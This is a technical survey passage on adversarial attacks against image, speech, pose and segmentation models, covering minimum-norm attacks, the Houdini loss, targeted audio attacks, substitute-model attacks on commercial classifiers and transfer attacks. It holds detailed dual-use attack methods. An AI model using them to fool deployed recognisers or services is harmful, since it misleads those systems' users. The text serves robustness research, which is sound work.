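**FMN.** DDN works only for ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Its Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack uses the difference between logits as its loss and treats ε as an upper limit. The perturbation can be shorter than ε, which gives the search more freedom. Until FMN finds an adversarial example, it sets ε by estimating the distance to the boundary with the same linear approximation as DeepFool. After that, it raises or lowers ε by ever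 smaller percentages. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with settings tuned for each image, the median ℓ1 perturbation was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the best competing attack. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, FMN only matched the best existing attacks, and it sometimes did worse on defended models with noisy or flat gradients. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version that tunes the attack's settings, starts with no limit on ε to give the search more freedom at first.

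### Changing as few inputs as possible

Attacks that minimise ℓ0 show which few input features can change a model's answer. Finding the smallest set exactly is intractable in general, because the number of possible combinations grows too fast, so these attacks approximate it.

The **Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA)** alters pixels two at a time. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For each pair of pixels, the attacker adds up the derivatives of the target class's output to get α, and those of all the other classes' outputs to get β. Among pairs with positive α and negative β, the attacker chooses the one with the largest −αβ, changes both pixels and repeats. A pair with α = 3 and β = −2 scores 6, so it is chosen over a pair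 with α = 4 and β = −1, which scores 4. On MNIST, JSMA produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 97.10% of the time, altering 4.02% of the pixels on average and taking less than a second per image. It scales badly, because an ImageNet picture has so many pairs of inputs that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the logit version of JSMA changed 56 pixels on average, while their own ℓ0 attack changed 16.

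**σ-zero.** Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of altered inputs with a smooth function that has a gradient:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. Gradient descent on the sum alone would leave many tiny changes, so after each step the attacker also resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the model and falls when it doesn't. The attacker doesn't have to search for a penalty constant, because the attack's loss is zero for an adversarial example and at least 1 for any other image. On an undefended ImageNet network, σ-zero needed a median of 5 altered input values, compared with 12 for FMN. The closest competitor needed 7 and took 232 seconds per image, while σ-zero took 1.2.

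## Houdini: attacking speech, pose and segmentation systems

A speech recogniser produces a sentence, a pose estimator marks the positions of a person's joints, and a segmentation model labels every pixel of an image. Unlike an image classifier's single label, each of these outputs can be partly right. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) introduced a loss for attacking such models by targeting the scores researchers use to evaluate them.

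### Scores without a useful gradient

| Task | Evaluation score | Usual training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Word error rate: wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the length of the correct transcript | Negative log-probability of the correct transcript (CTC loss) |
| Pose estimation | Share of joints placed within half a head's length of their true positions | Squared error on a map of likely positions for each joint |
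| Segmentation | Intersection over union (IoU): for each class, the pixels correctly given that label, divided by all pixels that have the label in the output, the truth or both | Cross-entropy, averaged over pixels |

Researchers average IoU over the classes and call the result mean IoU, or mIoU.

All three scores depend on counting errors, so, like a single label, they change in jumps and have no useful gradient. If an attack gradually moves the estimated position of an elbow, the score stays the same until the estimate is half a head's length off, then drops suddenly.

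An attacker can raise the training loss instead, but a higher loss doesn't always mean more errors. For example, a model with 1,000 classes might give the correct class a probability of 0.002 and every other class about 0.001. The prediction is correct even though the cross-entropy loss is 6.2. If the model gives the correct class 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6, it makes an error with a loss of only 0.92. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) traces the problem to surrogate losses that are upper bounds on the error, because an attacker can maximize an upper bound without causing any errors.

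An older surrogate, the structured probit loss, tracks the score more closely. It adds random noise to the model's weights and averages the resulting scores, but each gradient step needs hundreds or thousands of runs of the model. Houdini adds noise to a single number instead, which gives a formula that needs only one run per step.

### The Houdini loss

Let g(y) be the score that the network gives to the correct output y, and g(ŷ) the score of the output ŷ that it predicts. The task loss ℓ(ŷ, y), such as the word error rate, measures how wrong the prediction is and is zero if ŷ = y. With γ for a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the loss is:

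Houdini = P[γ > g(y) − g(ŷ)] · ℓ(ŷ, y)

Write Δ for the gap g(y) − g(ŷ). The probability is the area under the bell curve to the right of Δ. Raising Δ slightly removes a thin strip from this area, and the strip's height is the height of the curve at Δ, which is e^(−Δ²/2)/√(2π). Since Δ rises with g(y) and falls with g(ŷ), the derivatives are:

∂Houdini/∂g(y) = −(1/√(2π)) · e^(−Δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

∂Houdini/∂g(ŷ) = +(1/√(2π)) · e^(−Δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

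Backpropagation then carries these values from the scores to the input. The task loss is just a fixed number in this calculation, so it doesn't need a gradient.

Suppose the gap is −1 and the task loss is 0.5. The probability that γ exceeds −1 is 0.84, so the Houdini loss is 0.42. The bell curve's height at −1 is 0.24, so the loss's derivative is −0.12 with respect to the correct output's score and +0.12 with respect to the predicted output's score. The attacker therefore changes the input to lower the first score and raise the second.

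Houdini is a lower bound on the task loss because it multiplies that loss by a probability, which can't exceed 1. A high Houdini loss therefore guarantees a task loss at least as high, a guarantee that an upper bound lacks. In the example, Houdini is 0.42 and the task loss is 0.5. If the wrong output's lead grows from 1 to 3, the probability rises to 0.999 and Houdini almost equals the task loss.

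When the prediction is already correct, as it is at the start of most attacks, the task loss is zero and so is the gradient of the formula. Cisse and colleagues avoid this by replacing ŷ with a stand-in, some other wrong output such as the one with the second-highest score. For pose estimation, they use the highest-scoring position that is more than half a head's length from the true one. For speech, they use the phrase "Forty Two" for every recording. But with a stand-in, Houdini is no longer a lower bound on the actual error. If the stand-in's score is 1 below the correct output's and its task loss is 0.5, the formula gives 0.08, although the model has made no mistake.

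The formula also shows that the task loss has less influence than the method's purpose suggests. The gradient for the input is:

∇ₓHoudini = (1/√(2π)) · e^(−Δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · [∇ₓg(ŷ) − ∇ₓg(y)]

Everything before the brackets is a positive number that changes the gradient's length but not its direction. A speech recogniser gives each whole transcript a single score, so this number, which includes the word error rate, has no effect on a sign step. The step simply moves the input away from the correct transcript and towards the chosen wrong one. The number matters if the attacker adds up separate losses for many joints or pixels, because it gives the most weight to those where the two scores are close.

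The gradient can also round to zero, as it did in distilled networks. This happens at a gap of 15, where the exponential is about 10⁻⁴⁹, though Cisse and colleagues expect the gap to be small in practice.

### Results on pose estimation and segmentation

Cisse and colleagues attacked an Hourglass network, then one of the best pose estimators, on 3,000 images. Using Houdini, they reduced the share of correctly located joints to zero in about 100 iterations, while attacks using the training loss had not done so after 300. The predicted poses still looked plausible, with typical mistakes such as confusing left and right limbs.

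The segmentation attack targeted the Dilation10 network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The table compares the perturbations for both tasks by their root-mean-square change per pixel. Each run ended when it stopped making progress or reached 300 iterations.

| Attack | Training loss | Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted, half the joints correct | 0.0048 | 0.0037 |
| Pose, untargeted, end of run | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
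| Pose, targeted, half the joints correct | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| Pose, targeted, end of run | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted, mIoU halved | 0.0037 | 0.0026 |
| Segmentation, untargeted, end of run | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, targeted, half performance | 0.0074 | 0.0054 |
| Segmentation, targeted, end of run | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini's perturbation was about 30% smaller than the comparison loss's when it halved the segmentation network's mIoU, and nearly 50% smaller at the end of the untargeted pose attack. For targeted attacks, the advantage was sometimes close to zero. Both NIPS reviewers of *Houdini* (2017) saw little difference between the losses on the image tasks, though one considered Houdini clearly better for speech.

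The targeted attacks could produce outputs unrelated to the picture. The pose network placed a standing person's joints as if the person were lying down, and the segmentation network's output for a street scene took the shape of a cartoon minion.

### Results on speech

The speech recogniser had an architecture similar to DeepSpeech 2 and a word error rate of 12% on clean recordings. Cisse and colleagues altered 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, under an ℓ∞ budget. At the smallest budget, 0.05, the training-loss attack raised the word error rate to 20%. Houdini raised it to about 46%, 2.3 times as high as the training-loss attack did, and produced a character error rate 1.8 times as high.

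This was Houdini's largest advantage, though the weight formula suggests it came from the phrase "Forty Two" rather than the word error rate. The training-loss attack only pushes the model away from the correct transcript, while Houdini also pulls it towards a particular wrong one. Testing both losses with the same wrong phrase would show how much the choice of loss contributed.

About 100 people took part in a listening test. They heard an original recording and its altered version, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. At least nine people judged each of the 100 pairs, and 53.73% of the answers were correct, against 50% for guessing. Cisse and colleagues concluded that the difference was not statistically significant. But with 900 independent answers, guesses would be right between about 46.7% and 53.3% of the time in 95% of tests, so a few listeners may have heard a difference.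 Answers from the same person or about the same recording are not fully independent, which weakens the evidence both for and against an audible difference. One NIPS reviewer heard buzzing in the audio samples and suspected that it came from the method used to turn spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time, back into audio.

### Making a recogniser output a chosen phrase

Houdini's targeted speech attacks mostly failed to produce the target transcript. When the target phrase sounded very different from the original, the model transcribed the audio incorrectly, but the result was often not close to the target. Even when the two sounded similar, the transcript did not match the target exactly. In one case the target was "a green thank saint frenzier" and the output was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia".

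Half a year later, Carlini and Wagner solved this problem in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) using the ordinary training loss. They attacked DeepSpeech, an earlier recogniser, on 100 recordings with ten randomly chosen target phrases each. Every attack made DeepSpeech output the exact target phrase.

The CTC loss suits this task because it covers every way of fitting the phrase to the recording. DeepSpeech divides the audio into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank. Merging repeated letters and then removing blanks turns the sequence "a a b – – b" into "abb". The probability of a phrase is the sum over all sequences that reduce to it, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. As the loss for the target approaches zero, the model assigns nearly all its probability to that phrase, so the transcript must match. In an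 untargeted attack, however, raising the loss of the correct transcript may not change any words.

The attack has the same form as their ℓ2 attack on images. It replaces the logit loss with the CTC loss and gradually lowers a limit on the perturbation's peak amplitude. After up to 5,000 steps, that peak averaged 31 decibels below the recording's, or about 1/35 of its amplitude. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card.

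A more specialised loss made the perturbations quieter. If the target is "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX", the CTC loss still falls when the A becomes more certain, although only the X needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a second stage with a loss that ignores any letter that is already the most likely, much like the loss in their image attack. This lowered the perturbation's average peak to 38 decibels below the recording's, or about 1/80 of its amplitude. However, the result was reliable only if the recogniser picked the most likely symbol in each frame. Recognisers that compare many possible transcripts often produced something close to the target but not identical.

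FGSM could make the system transcribe audio wrongly, but it could not produce a transcript the attacker had chosen. Moving the audio in the direction FGSM gave lowered the loss for the target transcript at first, but the loss soon levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the non-linear steps that turn sound into frequencies and the many recurrent steps that follow.

These perturbations stopped working when someone played the audio through a loudspeaker. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made progress on this by designing perturbations that still worked in simulated room acoustics. In a separate attack, they hid the perturbation from listeners beneath louder sounds at nearby frequencies, and the recognizer still transcribed the attacker's chosen sentence every time.

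Later attackers also stopped tailoring the perturbation to each recording. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong (2025) studied short sounds that an attacker trains once and then plays before other recordings to make OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribe them wrongly. A filter that removes high frequencies could be an effective defence.

A live attack has to start before the speaker has finished. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the speaker's next words from the words already spoken. A second network, trained to raise the CTC loss, uses the prediction and the earlier audio to produce a perturbation with at most 1/100 of the speech's energy. At best, the attack raised the word error rate of the Wav2Vec 2.0 recogniser from 2% to 35.6%. A similar network that wasn't given the text raised it to 15.2%.

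PGD reached only 17.0% in the same test, although it had the whole recording and the correct transcript. This is surprising because PGD could in principle have found any perturbation the live attack produced. Either PGD stopped well short of the highest CTC loss, or raising the CTC loss did not cause more wrong words. The second explanation is the mismatch Houdini was meant to solve, but Xie and colleagues did not test a loss based on word errors.

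### The Google Voice test

Cisse and colleagues also played a few original and altered recordings to a phone running Google Voice, whose model they could not inspect. They published the transcripts of two. The app made small mistakes on the originals and much larger ones on the altered versions, turning "silver candlesticks" into "furnace filter count six". The researchers concluded that adversarial examples for speech transfer between models, as they do for images.

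Two recordings show at most that this can happen. Cisse and colleagues report no success rate or comparison with random noise of the same loudness. The buzzing that the reviewer heard could also be the cause, if it was only in the altered recordings.

Later studies found transfer much harder for speech than for images. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, reports that optimised attacks are unlikely to transfer even between models with the same architecture, training data and random seed. Small random differences in how graphics cards carry out training can move the decision boundary. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites targeted attacks similarly failing to transfer between copies of DeepSpeech 2 trained with different random seeds.

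*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) hypothesizes that the more specific an attack's target is, the less likely the attack is to transfer. It points out that CIFAR-10 has only ten possible labels, while there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words. Houdini's attack on Google Voice was untargeted, so it had a better chance of transferring than most of the attacks in these studies.

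Xie and colleagues measured untargeted transfer. Perturbations designed for Wav2Vec 2.0 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a closely related model, from about 2% to as much as 19%. Against Whisper, which works differently, four versions of the attack left the error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. It is unknown how similar Google Voice was to the model that Cisse and colleagues attacked, so their result could reflect either a real effect or a lucky choice of recordings. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) still lists poor transfer as a main weakness of speech attacks, and describes an attempt to improve transfer by altering learned speech features instead of the sound wave.

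### Better losses for segmentation

The clearest evidence that a specialised loss helps comes from segmentation. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain why cross-entropy works badly. An attacker has to change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more at once. But the gradient of cross-entropy is largest for pixels the model already gets badly wrong, so the attack focuses mostly on pixels that no longer need changing.

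One remedy, masked cross-entropy, leaves every pixel that is already misclassified out of the loss. Some of those pixels can then switch back to the correct label, but the attack usually lowers accuracy further than older attacks do.

Another version targets mIoU. Researchers compute this score over all test images together, so an attacker can't lower it directly one image at a time. Croce and colleagues use the fact that a class's IoU is never higher than the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly. Lowering this share far enough for every class must therefore lower mIoU. In practice, they divide each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of pixels of its class in the training data, so that small classes count as much as large ones.

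*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the pixel weights gradually. Its loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient with respect to p by p^(1−q), where p is the probability the model assigns to a pixel's correct class. At q = −2, a pixel with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.73 and one with p = 0.1 gets 0.001, so the attack concentrates on pixels the model classifies correctly and confidently. During the attack, q rises steadily to 1, where the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

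The table shows results on Pascal VOC images for a network trained to resist attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. SegPGD and CosPGD are earlier attacks that also reweight pixels. The last row comes from Croce and colleagues and the others from Matyasko and colleagues.

| Loss | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.1% | 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 35.9% | 11.6% |
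| CosPGD | 34.6% | 12.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 30.7% | 9.7% |
| Masked cross-entropy, balanced by class | 36.9% | 6.7% |

The balanced loss gives the lowest mIoU but not the lowest accuracy, so the best loss depends on the score the attacker wants to lower. Matyasko and colleagues rank their attack first on average for both scores, but they did not test the balanced loss. The balanced loss gives the lower mIoU in seven of the nine combinations of defended network and budget that both papers cover. The comparison is reasonably fair because the two papers report nearly the same results for masked cross-entropy.

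The optimiser also matters. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, CosPGD left this network with 56.6% accuracy. When Matyasko and colleagues gave every loss the same step-size rule and schedule, starting with twice the budget and then shrinking it, the network's accuracy under CosPGD fell to 34.6%. Much of CosPGD's apparent weakness therefore came from how it searched rather than from its loss.

On undefended networks, the choice of attack makes little practical difference. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) lists results for a network whose mIoU falls from 76.9% to 4.1% under BIM and to 0.1% under CosPGD, which makes the output useless in both cases.

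The attack in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and then spreads to more confident ones, almost the reverse of TsallisPGD's order. It brought an undefended network's mIoU below 3% in ten steps. Song and colleagues also report that training on the attack's images makes networks somewhat more robust. Croce and colleagues, by contrast, found that training with the losses they designed gave no improvement over cross-entropy. Song's team tested their trained networks only with PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack, so their results may overstate the benefit.

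For pose estimation, an attacker can also use the score directly, without a surrogate loss. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (2026) compares the joints that a model finds in the original and altered video frames, and uses their similarity to guide the next change. The attack needs repeated queries to the model but no gradient. Each frame's perturbation starts from the previous frame's.

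## Attacking a remote classifier through a locally trained substitute

Cisse and colleagues attacked Google Voice with perturbations made for a different model. An attacker who can send inputs to the target and read its answers can prepare better by first training a local model to imitate it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used such a model, which they call a substitute, to attack image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Their black-box attack uses only the labels the target returns.

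### Training the substitute

The attacker starts with a few seed images of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, and chooses a network design that suits the task. The attacker then repeats four steps:

1. Send each new image to the target and record the label it returns.
2. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled images so far.
3. For each image, compute how the substitute's output for the recorded label responds to each pixel.
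4. Make a new image by moving every pixel a fixed distance λ in the direction that raises this output, and add it to the set.

With F for the substitute and O(x) for the target's label, the new image is:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_O(x)(x))

Papernot and colleagues call the procedure Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the table of derivatives that JSMA also uses. It places queries where the substitute's output changes fastest, because the attacker needs more labels there to learn the target's decision boundary. Substitutes trained on randomly perturbed images failed to learn from the target's labels.

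Each round doubles the number of images, and labeling each image takes one query. A set of 100 seeds grows to 800 images after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To save queries, the attacker can stop doubling after three rounds and augment only 400 randomly chosen images in each later round, for a total of 2,000 after six rounds. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds also helps, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels beyond the valid range, where clipping cancels the change. Against one locally trained network, reversing the sign raised agreement between substitute and target on test images from 78% to 89%.

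### Results on three commercial services

Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training digits to each service, which trained a classifier automatically and kept its details hidden. They then used FGSM on their substitutes to alter 10,000 test digits, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sent the altered images to the services' classifiers.

| Target (error on clean digits) | Substitute | Queries | Error under attack |
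|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind (5.0%) | Neural network, 150 MNIST seeds | about 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind (5.0%) | Neural network, 100 hand-drawn seeds | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon (7.8%) | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Amazon (7.8%) | Logistic regression, fewer images per round | 2,000 | 95.83% |
| Amazon (7.8%) | Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% |
| Google (8%) | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
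| Google (8%) | Logistic regression, fewer images per round | 2,000 | 97.72% |
| Google (8%) | Neural network | 6,400 | 97.17% |

The paper doesn't give a query count for the first row, but six doublings of 150 seeds would require 9,600. The researchers drew the seeds for the second row on a laptop trackpad, and the attack lost little effectiveness, so it doesn't depend on having images from the target's own dataset.

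The two MetaMind substitutes classified only 81% and 67% of clean test digits correctly. On a local traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, where the attack succeeded on 64% to 69% of images, the least accurate of three substitutes worked at least as well as the other two. A substitute can mislabel many inputs and still be useful to the attacker if its gradients point in directions that also fool the target.

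Figures from Papernot and colleagues suggest that the substitute's architecture matters, although they conclude that its effect is limited. With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.4, attacks built on a substitute with the same architecture as a local target fooled that target on 76% of digits. Attacks built on other networks with convolutional layers, which detect the same small pattern anywhere in an image, succeeded on 61% to 66%, and those built on networks without such layers on 43% to 54%. The budget matters even more. For one substitute, raising ε from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the success rate against the local target from 22% to 85%.

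The targets were also simpler than most commercial products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google's Prediction API trains on the customer's own data, whereas its Cloud Vision service comes already trained on Google's much larger dataset. The 2016 results therefore come from small digit classifiers running on hidden infrastructure.

A substitute can also get around some defences. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a local target on FGSM images with ε = 0.15, then attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM caused errors on 10% of digits when it used the target's own gradients and on 39% when it used a substitute's. The defence had mainly masked the target's gradients. When they trained the target with ε = 0.3, both attacks caused errors on only about 1% of digits.

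### Why adversarial examples transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use FGSM's straight-line approximation to calculate how much a perturbation made on a surrogate raises the target's loss. Let ĝ be the surrogate's input gradient and g the target's. With an ℓ2 budget, the best step on the surrogate is ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂, and it changes the target's loss by about:

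ε · (g · ĝ) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), the surrogate's is (1, 0) and ε is 0.1. A white-box attacker raises the loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Since cos θ is 0.6, the transferred perturbation raises the loss by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

A surrogate can be useful even when the cosine is small. For an image of 784 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the gradient, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 is about eight times as useful as random noise of the same length. The factor ‖g‖₂ depends only on the target, so some targets are easier to attack from any surrogate.

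A sign step uses only the gradient's sign at each pixel, so it transfers better when the substitute's signs match the target's. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs on MNIST and found far more agreement than chance would produce, mostly in the centre of the image, where the digit is. Agreement increased as the substitute trained. Their statistical score is a poor guide to which substitute is best, though, because it was lowest for the one that copied the target's architecture, whose attacks transferred best.

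Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks built on simpler surrogates usually transfer better. They trained several kinds of model to tell 8s from 9s, each with strong and with weak regularisation. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker made no queries. On average, attacks built on the strongly regularised surrogates caused more errors on the targets, even with a fifth of the training data. Similarly, the 2013 attack on PDF detectors needed only 100 files to train its surrogate.

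A complex model's loss surface changes a lot when the model trains on a different sample of the same data, so an attack may climb a peak that exists only on the surrogate. A smoother surrogate has fewer such peaks, although attacks on it also need larger perturbations. Demontis and colleagues saw the same pattern with Android malware, but they warn that complexity can be compared only between models of the same type.

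Transferred attacks also fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests resisted attack much better in the malware test, where the attacker could change only a few features and so left most of the trees unaffected. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper to the 2016 attack, reports transfer between many other pairs of learning methods.

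*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the similar gradients of independently trained models to faint patterns in the data that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Models trained on similar data learn the same patterns, so one perturbation can mislead them all. To test this, the researchers took adversarial examples for a ResNet-50 network, gave them the wrong labels that the attack had aimed for, and trained five other architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from these images should share the most patterns with ResNet-50, and they were more vulnerable to its adversarial examples.

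*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that these patterns are useful only within one style of training. It compares two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on labels and one trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image. Attacks designed against one training objective had little effect on the network trained with the other. Attacks may therefore not transfer between models trained on the same data if the models learned different tasks from it.

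### Overfitting to one surrogate

An attack that takes many steps can fit its surrogate too closely to transfer well. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) used Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target, with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. The iterative attack BIM fooled the surrogate on every image but the target on only 22.8%, and extra steps made transfer worse. The single-step attack FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%.

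Dong and colleagues compare this to training a model on too little data, with the perturbation in place of the model and the surrogates in place of the training data. Neighbouring models have similar decision boundaries, but each also misclassifies inputs in small regions of its own, and an iterative attack easily ends up in one of them.

**Momentum.** Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

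gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)

The best value of μ was about 1, which adds up the rescaled gradients with equal weight. Suppose a pixel's entries in three successive rescaled gradients are in the ratio 5, −2 and 4. BIM moves the pixel up, down and up again, a net change of one step. The running totals are in the ratio 5, 3 and 7, so MI-FGSM moves it up three times. A brief reversal in the gradient, perhaps due to a quirk of the surrogate, no longer changes the pixel's direction.

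MI-FGSM transferred to Inception v4 on 48.8% of images and still fooled the surrogate on every image. As the example shows, steadier directions use more of the perturbation budget, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the larger ℓ2 norm may itself account for part of the gain.

**Input transformations.** The attacker can also compute the gradient on altered copies of the image, such as copies shifted by a few pixels, and look for a perturbation that works on all of them. For shifts, it is quicker to blur the gradient, which approximates averaging over many shifted copies. The resulting perturbation depends less on how one surrogate responds to exact pixel positions.

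A perturbation that fools several models is more likely to exploit a weakness they share with the target. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and ran MI-FGSM on the ensemble. The attack fooled Inception v3, which was not one of the three, on 87.9% of images, compared with 69.8% for the best single substitute. Averaging probabilities instead of logits gave 83.3%, and averaging losses gave 81.9%.

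Three target models were trained on adversarial examples from other models as well as their own. Attacks on each target used an ensemble of six surrogates, including the other two defended networks, and succeeded on 23% to 40% of images. The method won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS conference.

### Transfer attacks since then

By 2026 researchers had published more than a hundred transfer attacks, often with different settings. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into six classes. One class changes how the attacker uses the gradient, another transforms the input, and a third combines several surrogates. A fourth replaces cross-entropy with a different objective, often one based on the network's internal features. A fifth changes how signals and gradients pass through the surrogate, and the last trains a separate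 network to generate the perturbations.

Wang and colleagues retested the attacks on 1,000 images with ε = 16/255, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and found that some newer methods did no better than established ones. The table lists error rates for five gradient-based attacks. VMI-FGSM averages the gradient over nearby points, and GRA also samples nearby points. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The paper's averages, which include the surrogate, are 30.3% for FGSM, 27.7% for BIM, 38.3% for MI-FGSM, 52.7% for VMI-FGSM and 67.9% for GRA. The last column of the table excludes the surrogate.

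| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network | Average of all 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% | 65.4% |

All these attacks except FGSM fool the surrogate almost every time, so success on the surrogate is a poor way to choose between them. The adversarially trained network's error rate hardly changes from one attack to the next until GRA. That rate counts every wrong label, so it may include many errors the network would make without an attack.

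**Adversarially trained surrogates.** Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa reported in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) that networks trained to resist attack make better surrogates. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and tested a subset of eight surrogates and 16 targets, with ε = 16 and 2,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

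| Surrogate | Normally trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The advantage is six percentage points against normal targets and 35 against adversarially trained ones, and it appeared with both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Awad and colleagues conclude that publishing robust models could endanger other robust models.

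*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already recommended robust surrogates, though they helped less when trained with larger perturbation budgets. This advice also fits the finding that smooth surrogates transfer well. In CIFAR-10 tests, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) got the best transfer from surrogates whose training smoothed the loss with respect to both the weights and the input.

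A sign step moves a pixel by the full step size α, even if its gradient is tiny. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaMI, an attack that gives each pixel its own step size. AdaMI keeps a running average v of the pixel's squared momentum and moves the pixel by α · g / √(v + δ), where g is its current momentum and δ is a small constant that prevents very large steps. If a pixel's momentum has typically been 0.10 and is now 0.02, AdaMI moves it by about 0.2α, while MI-FGSM, which uses sign steps, moves it by α.

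Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges at the best possible rate on convex problems, where MI-FGSM may not converge at all. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so the evidence for better transfer is experimental. The researchers report gains across several architectures and describe a variant, AdaNCS, as the most transferable attack of its kind that they know of.

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) adjusts the surrogate's weights, the perturbation and the perturbation's starting point together. It argues that tuning them separately often produces only an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate.

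### Combining a surrogate with queries

If the target returns class scores, the attacker can do without a surrogate. The ZOO attack estimates the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time by a small amount h in both directions:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ changes only input i. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs, so one complete gradient would take 536,406 queries, at two queries per input. Some later attacks, such as NES, estimate the gradient from a limited number of random directions. Others, such as SimBA and Square Attack, try random changes and keep the ones that help, without estimating the gradient.

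An attacker can use a surrogate to reduce the number of queries to the target. The attacker can follow the surrogate's gradient, or use the surrogate to screen candidate changes and query the target only with promising ones. The attacker can also keep retraining the surrogate on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did before their attack began.

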